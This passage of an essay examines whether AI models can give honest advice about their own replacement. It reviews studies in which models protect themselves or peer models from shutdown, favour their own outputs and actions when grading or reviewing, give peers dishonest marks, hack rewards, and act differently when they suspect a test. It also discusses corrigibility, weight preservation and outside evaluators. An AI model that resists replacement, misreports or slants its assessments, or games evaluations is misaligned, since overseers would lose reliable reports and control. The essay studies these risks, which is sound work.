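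Other models preferred successors from their own developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 accepted GPT-5.2 in 68% of trials, more often than it accepted models from other developers. Some of this could be sound advice, since a company may find it easier to stay with one supplier, but the models could also have learned in training to favour their developer's products.

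### Other tests of replacement

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models on decisions about their own shutdown. GPT-4o protected itself 1% of the time when the scenario involved no other model and 43% of the time when it involved one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure rose from 2% to 83%. Yang sorts the four models into three profiles, and it appears that one of the other two consistently complied while the other refused on principle.

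Two models thus seemed almost unbiased in one version of the test but showed a great deal of bias in another, which is a reason not to treat any single rate as a fixed property of a model. However, adding a peer AI changes the story as well as what is at stake, and a scenario in which two AI systems face shutdown may look more like fiction.

The paper by Migliarini and colleagues gives no rates for models released since their tests. Results from repeating the test on newer models could be harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Even if such a model had a low rate, it might give different advice when nobody seems to be testing it.

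### Grading their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because people are slower and more expensive. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models rated their own writing above other texts that human readers considered equally good. The three models they tested could also pick out their own writing more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own writing rose or fell in proportion.

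A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, and were more often right to do so. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was correct, the two best models were right over 95% of the time when they preferred their own.

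The same models judged poorly when their own answers were wrong. The largest Qwen model preferred its own incorrect mathematics answer to a correct one 86% of the time. Both results can be true if a model is usually right. Suppose it is right in 95 out of 100 disputes, and prefers its own answer in all 95 and in four of the five where it is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 self-preferences (96%) are deserved, but it has missed 80% of its own mistakes. Similarly, an incumbent that is usually better than the proposed alternatives could look reliable and still fail to recognise the rare successor that ought to replace it.

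Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that self-preference causes those mistakes. A question that a model gets wrong is probably hard for it, so the model may also misjudge other answers to that question. They reran four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured the substitute just as much, self-preference did not explain the mistake.

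About half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. On a reading test, for example, one Qwen model voted for its own inferior answers 30% of the time, but it voted for other models' equally poor answers slightly more often. But one of Google's Gemma models still favoured itself, choosing its own inferior answers in about 44% of cases, 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' equally poor ones. So self-preference in graders seems to be real but smaller and less widespread than the first studies suggested.

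None of these graders had anything to lose from a bad mark. The results show that a model can misjudge its own work even when it doesn't risk being replaced, but they don't show how it would judge a proposal to replace it.

### Reviewing their own actions

Some companies have a model oversee its own work. They let it write computer code or send emails, and then ask it whether what it did was safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this position in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They showed each model the same action, either presented by the user in a new conversation or placed in the conversation as the model's own earlier contribution.

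Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one test, malicious comments hidden in a program led models to write insecure code. The models were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own work. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it appeared to have just leaked the document itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

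Self-review also made the model worse at telling good work from bad. When it rated code in a new conversation, a piece that worked had about a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that failed. The chance fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same reply in which it wrote it. Most of the drop came from generous ratings for code that failed.

Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Lehr and colleagues, where one sentence about identity was enough. But those experiments asked about products associated with a name, while Khullar and colleagues asked about a particular action, and a model might treat the two differently.

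The result also makes some other tests less reassuring. *Section 4b* summarises part of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. It describes a test of whether Anthropic's models gave transcripts higher ratings when told that Claude had written them. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its ratings by more. If Khullar and colleagues are right, telling a model who wrote something is the weakest way to produce the bias, so a model that shows little bias in this test could still show a large bias when it reviews what it has just done.

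Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias. It did in the two-role test and in the study by Chen and colleagues. But Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that it helped once they corrected for difficult questions, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit.

No study described here involves asking a model whether its developer should monitor it more closely or switch it off more readily, which would be the closest equivalent to asking an agency about its own inspectorate. There is evidence only that models are sometimes poor at inspecting themselves.

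### Other models and AI in general

A developer might ask a different model to do the review so that the reviewer isn't judging its own work, but the reviewer may still have reasons to be lenient. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that all eight models it tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes cases in which a model gave a peer dishonest marks. GAO thought it too speculative to suppose that evaluators at Fort Lee would protect their colleagues' jobs. There is now at least some experimental evidence that AI systems protect their peers, although the scenarios were staged and how often the models did this varied with the details.

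A bias towards AI in general would matter when the incumbent is a person, for example if the minister asks a language model whether AI could take over taxi licensing. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five suggestions on what to study, where to invest, which career to follow or what company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first.

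That could be good advice, so the study also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. It used pairs of closely matched jobs, changing only the title from one unrelated to AI to one related to AI. The models' estimates rose by about 10%, while the real difference in pay was under 3%. All 11 models overestimated pay by more for AI jobs than for the others.

These models weren't advising anyone to replace staff, and inflated salaries could reflect excited news coverage as easily as favouritism. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) is closer to the minister's question. It examines whether models show the same distrust of algorithmic advice that people do. It compares models' stated attitudes with their choices and finds biases both for and against algorithms. A minister therefore could not safely correct for a pro-AI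 bias by marking down every recommendation that favours AI.

### How developers use models to assess models

Developers already rely on such assessments. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make these ratings. The models were therefore helping to assess how much of the researchers' work they had taken over.

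A constant tendency to exaggerate could not by itself explain such a large increase, because it would have raised the February figure too. A growing tendency could explain some of it, and so could a change in what people wrote down about their work. Researchers could test how far to trust the level of the figures by rating a random sample without seeing the models' answers. The company also has conflicting interests in the figure, since a high number may impress investors but alarm regulators.

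Models also help with safety assessments of themselves. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, highlights Anthropic's admission that it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. Anthropic had cited time pressure, much as the Air Force had claimed it had nobody else to evaluate contractors at Wright-Patterson.

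Debugging the software used to test it gives a model some influence over its own results. Suppose the software contains ten faults that make the model look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. If the model fixes eight of the first kind and four of the second, each correction will be valid, but the final result will still make the model look better than it is. Nobody has shown that this happened with Opus 4.6, but a reader of the results couldn't tell without a separate search for the remaining faults.

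Anthropic has also had one model, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment report on another, Claude Opus 4.7. The report covers whether Opus 4.7 behaves as Anthropic intends. In its published comment, Mythos Preview wrote that the evaluators had worked under time pressure and had left some things unexplained. The review was evidently not a formality, but it criticised the evaluators' haste, which is different from finding fault with its sister model.

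Even an honest reviewer from the same model family may share the blind spots of the system it assesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's later assessment, arguing that agreement among related evaluators may reflect shared assumptions. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same problems.

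In the largest example, Anthropic used Claude to look for past incidents involving Claude models. The models had reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations, because someone had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

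People could hardly have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the alternative was probably to check far fewer. Finding all four known incidents is useful but weak evidence that the method works. A reviewer that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and the four that Anthropic already knew about may have been the easiest to spot.

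## Do the human remedies carry over to AI systems?

Severance pay can make officials more honest because they care about money, and recusal works if someone without a stake can take over. A developer who wants honest advice from a language model about its own replacement first has to ask whether the model has anything to lose.

### Does a model have a stake?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI systems with human agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. A human agent has her own goals, so her employer has to give her a reason to serve his, whereas an AI system's designer chooses its goal, so in principle the system and its designer share the same one.

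In practice, designers can't specify everything they care about. They write a *reward function*, a rule for scoring what the system does, and train the system to score well. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once training has begun, any gap between the reward function and what people want can create a conflict of interest. An advanced system that expected people to rewrite its reward function might withhold information to keep the old one, much as an agency might hide an unfavourable study.

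Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Migliarini and colleagues start from this argument.

Migliarini and colleagues mention a dispute over whether AI agents' apparent resistance to shutdown comes from their instructions. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some agents had resisted being shut down, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions might explain it. A system told both to finish a task and to let people switch it off halfway has to disregard one of those instructions.

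If confusing instructions cause the bias, clearer ones should remove it. In the two-role test, the instruction to accept replacement removed most of the bias, which favours the sceptics, but some remained.

Whether a model's interests matter morally is a separate question. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has a team examining whether advanced AI systems could be conscious, and that its public stance on this sets it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model's advice could be honest or biased whether or not the model is conscious.

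The developer earns money when customers adopt its new model and loses money when they leave for a rival. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, leaves open whether companies that spend heavily on AI agents can expect those agents to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree. When a customer asks a model whether to switch to a competitor, the developer's interest could affect the answer through training, even if the model itself has nothing to lose. Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether some models' preference for their own developer's successors came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had learned about product families.

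### Where the comparison with people fails

Kolt examines three ways of controlling human agents: giving them incentives, monitoring them, and penalising them. He thinks all three may work poorly on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Pay and fines rely on self-interest, which an AI agent may lack. A developer could try to build self-interest into the agent. But Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program which cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The developer would be creating the problem that severance pay is meant to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

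Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas the traditional remedies address motivation. A model might understate a successor's abilities because it can't judge them, and no payment would correct that. But failures of competence and motivation can be hard to separate. The models that rated insecure code as safer when it appeared to be their own judged badly, and their mistakes consistently favoured themselves.

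*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, adds that the legal proposals rely heavily on the common law of principal and agent, and neglect civil law and other traditions.

More basically, the taxi minister needs her officials' knowledge, but a developer may not need the incumbent model's. A language model doesn't usually remember its past conversations unless someone stores them, so the developer or the customer may hold a better record of its work than it does. Kolt notes that AI agents can be designed to record their activities automatically. The developer can often give those records to a different assessor and lose very little by leaving the incumbent out.

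This advantage shrinks as agents become more independent. An agent that has run a company's online shop for a year may have made thousands of decisions that nobody has reviewed. It may also have created other agents to do parts of the work. Kolt asks whether these subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the people it works for. If they report only to the agent, an incumbent could have them test its successor and then choose which results to pass on.

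Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the danger using economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A developer has formal authority to switch off an agent, but may have little real authority if the agent alone knows how well the shop is doing. The agent may then have a reason to keep it that way.

### Recusal

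An official can't forget that she works for the taxi agency, so a minister who wants a neutral assessor has to find someone else. A developer can use the same model without mentioning that it is the incumbent, as Migliarini and colleagues did in the neutral version of their test. Recusal can therefore take almost no effort when the evidence is a table of scores with the names removed.

Hiding which system wrote which answers is harder when the assessor has to read them. Models can sometimes recognise their own writing, so removing the names may not be enough. The developer could have a third model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, but that might also remove differences in quality.

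A different model may also be biased, depending on who made it. A model from the same developer may share the incumbent's blind spots, while one from a rival may favour the rival's products, as the contractor would favour itself. The developer could use one of each and look closely at where they disagree, though they may also agree on a mistake that both learned from similar training data.

Kolt thinks using AI agents to monitor other AI agents is promising but potentially dangerous. The monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and people who trust the monitors may stop checking for themselves. He still expects developers to need some AI monitoring, because it makes little sense to rely only on people to supervise systems that are supposed to outperform them.

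### Making a system indifferent

The closest equivalent of severance pay is a change to the system's goal. Suppose a system expects 80 points of reward if it stays in use and 10 if the developer replaces it. If the developer adds 70 points to the reward for being replaced, the system expects 80 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. The developer can add these points for free, whereas the minister would have had to pay her officials.

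*Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015), named for a system's willingness to let people correct it, analyses a proposal to make an AI system indifferent to being replaced by adding reward to make up for what it would lose. The added reward must always equal the difference between what the system expects from continuing and what it expects from being replaced. Suppose it expects 80 points from continuing and 10 from replacement, so the added reward is 70. If its prospects from continuing fell to 60 and the added reward stayed at 70, it would still expect 80 from replacement and might do bad work in order to be replaced. An indifferent system also has no reason to keep its off switch working or to make any new systems it builds indifferent.

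Another weakness of indifference is that it removes the reason to lie without giving the system a reason to tell the truth or work hard on the report. Like the taxi director with well-chosen severance pay, an indifferent system might be honest if it had even a slight tendency towards honesty, but its training would have to supply that tendency.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that Soares and colleagues were not optimistic about designing powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate changes to their goals, and they describe the results in this area as mainly theoretical. It is also unclear how to apply these results to a language model. Developers train the model with rewards, but it doesn't normally add up points when it answers a question, so there may be no total to which a developer could add 70.

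Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that uncertainty may help. Suppose a system wants only what is best for its developer, and keeping it would be either 10 points better for the developer than replacing it or 10 points worse. The system thinks it 60% likely that it is better. If it gives an honest report, the developer will choose correctly 90% of the time. It can expect these results:

- If it misleads the developer into keeping it: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
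- If it reports honestly: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

The system does better by being honest, because the developer may catch its mistake. But if it were 95% sure it was right, misleading the developer would be worth 9 points and honesty only 8.5. An overconfident system can therefore have a reason to mislead even without a selfish interest, much like officials who sincerely believe in their agency.

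Economists have found that when an agent's work is hard to measure, the simplest remedy is sometimes to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that the agent gains whenever the business does. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for the success of the whole enterprise instead of its own task. Such a system would recommend a better successor because the enterprise would benefit. But the designer would then have to specify what counts as success, and the difficulty of specifying goals was the original problem.

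### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses extensively internally. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and to keep a report with the weights.

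Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that retiring a model has drawbacks for users who value it, limits research, and may create risks to safety and to the model's own welfare. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

The welfare reason for preserving a model's weights applies only if models have welfare. The safety reason applies either way, because a model that has learned to act as if it wants to survive might behave badly when it expects to be deleted. If the weights are preserved, replacing the model no longer means deleting it.

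Preserving a retired model's weights is cheaper than giving a person severance pay. *On model weight preservation* reports that Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost first step, but says the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public grow roughly in line with their number. Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models.

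The promise also comes at the right time, since a model can learn of it before anyone asks for its advice. Whether it makes the advice more honest depends on what influences the model's behaviour. Storage does nothing for a model that acts as if it wants to stay in use or go on helping its users, just as severance pay does little for an official who cares about the agency itself. The model also has to treat the promise as true, and it may have seen many invented promises in tests.

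A developer could run the two-role test with and without a sentence saying that the model's weights will be preserved. The neutral version would have to include the same sentence, because stored weights make a replacement easier to reverse, which could affect even a neutral assessment.

The interviews are less useful for deciding whether to replace a model, because they take place after Anthropic has decided to retire it. They could still show what the model objects to, and Anthropic could consider that when it retires the next one.

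### Written rules for models

Developers can also write rules about how a model should behave when its own future is at issue. In its constitution, the main document it has written for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, and to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, without special leniency.

A rule against leniency suits a model reviewing copies of itself, but an incumbent assessing its successor is more likely to be too harsh. A stricter version might require the model to give the assessment it would give if it had no connection with either system, which is roughly what the two-role test measures. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Anthropic says some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A developer that built a specialised model to assess others would therefore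 have to check which rules that model had learned.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) barred its models from pursuing self-preservation or revenue for OpenAI as goals of their own, and stated that people should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. But one of OpenAI's three aims for the document is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, so the company's own interests influence the rules.

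OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the Spec now includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compares the two versions and finds the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

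The difference in approach matters because no list of rules can cover every way to slant a report. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker whose contract pays her only for moving boxes. If a vase is in her way, she walks around it, because law and custom fill in what her contract leaves out. A robot trained only to move boxes would knock the vase over. Likewise, an experienced official knows that she shouldn't omit an unfavourable year from a costing, whether or not a rule forbids it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to consult such norms too. Training a model's character might help it to fill the gaps, but it is easier to check whether a model has followed a precise rule.

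Neither approach guarantees the result. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's own rules prohibited. OpenAI now has its own tests of whether its models follow its rules, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The tests are useful, but OpenAI is then judging its own products against rules it wrote.

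Models also help apply the rules to later models. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data. If that data passed some of a model's own preferences on to its successor, an assessor with the same preferences might not notice anything wrong. The taxi agency would have a similar problem if its officials trained the contractor's staff and then assessed the contractor.

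### Can a model's stated reasoning serve as disclosure?

A developer already knows which model is the incumbent, so a declaration of interest from the model adds little. The model's written reasoning might add much more, because the developer could see why it recommended keeping itself.

Developers can sometimes detect bias by reading what a model writes about its plans. In the two-role study, one model wrote that it would bring up integration costs to defend the incumbent. A developer who read that would have good reason to reject the model's report.

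Reasoning that shows no self-interest is only limited evidence that a model's recommendation is impartial. Migliarini and colleagues argue that a model can learn to sound safe without learning to make safe decisions, so it may deny any wish to survive and still recommend itself. Their tests give this some support. One model's self-preservation rate stayed at about 77% when it was told that it was an honest, helpful and harmless assistant. A developer who punished suspicious sentences during training would probably see fewer of them, but the recommendations might not change.

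Customers may not see a model's reasoning at all. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI said it doesn't show users or outside developers the full reasoning of some models, except possibly as a summary, because the reasoning may include unacceptable content and showing it could benefit competitors. A customer deciding whether to change supplier therefore depends on its current supplier, which has a stake in the decision, for the most revealing evidence.

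Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest watching what a system does instead. If people can correct a system's actions, each correction is a bigger setback for a badly aligned system, because it moves the system further from its goal. Readily asking for correction may therefore be a sign that a system is well aligned. They also point out that a clever system could pass this test by asking for help often, but only on matters where it expected people to agree with it. An agency could do the same by inviting auditors to inspect its best office.

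### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer can address the developer's conflict of interest as well as the model's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to admitting them and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

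Evaluators inside a company can see records it would not publish and can check whether its staff relied on one model's opinion of another. But if the pollution audits in Gujarat are a guide, the value of the pledges will depend a good deal on who selects and pays the evaluators. It will also depend on whether the evaluators can publish without permission.

Legal requirements can be much weaker. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Kolt notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in some contexts. But such rules mainly constrain the developer. An evaluator who used the incumbent model to summarise thousands of test results could still bring the model's bias back into an otherwise independent report.

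### Checking and training a model's advice

A developer can use the role swap as a routine check as well as a research method, by asking for every recommendation in both roles and disregarding the advice when the answers conflict. With gpt-oss-20b, this would have left a usable answer in about 44% of the scenarios. The developer would at least know which answers to discard, which the minister can't know about her officials' advice.

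A developer can also ask a model the same question many times. Suppose the model's estimates of a successor's score vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and are also 3 points too low on average. Averaging 100 independent estimates cuts the random variation to 1 point, but the average is still 3 points too low. Repetition makes a bias easier to measure if the developer has a neutral answer for comparison, but without one it could make a biased answer look precise.

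The hardest problem comes when the developer tries to train the bias away. Migliarini and colleagues warn against using their test as a training target because this could hide the misbehaviour without affecting its cause. They also warn that describing a successor as a continuation of the incumbent might only make a model look less biased.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a similar problem with teachers. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, a developer who rewarded a model for giving the same answer in both roles might make its answers more consistent but its judgement worse.

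Test awareness may make this bias harder to detect. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation", the self-preservation rate of Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while that of Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose slightly. The fall was smaller than the model's usual variation between runs, so it may have been chance. If it was real, a developer who relied on obvious tests would underestimate the bias in a model that reasons before it answers.

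Publishing a test also lets later models learn it. Migliarini and colleagues marked their data so that developers can exclude it from training, but this works only if they use the marker. To find out whether training has changed a model's advice, a developer needs new scenarios that resemble the model's ordinary work. Ideally, someone else would write them and keep them secret.
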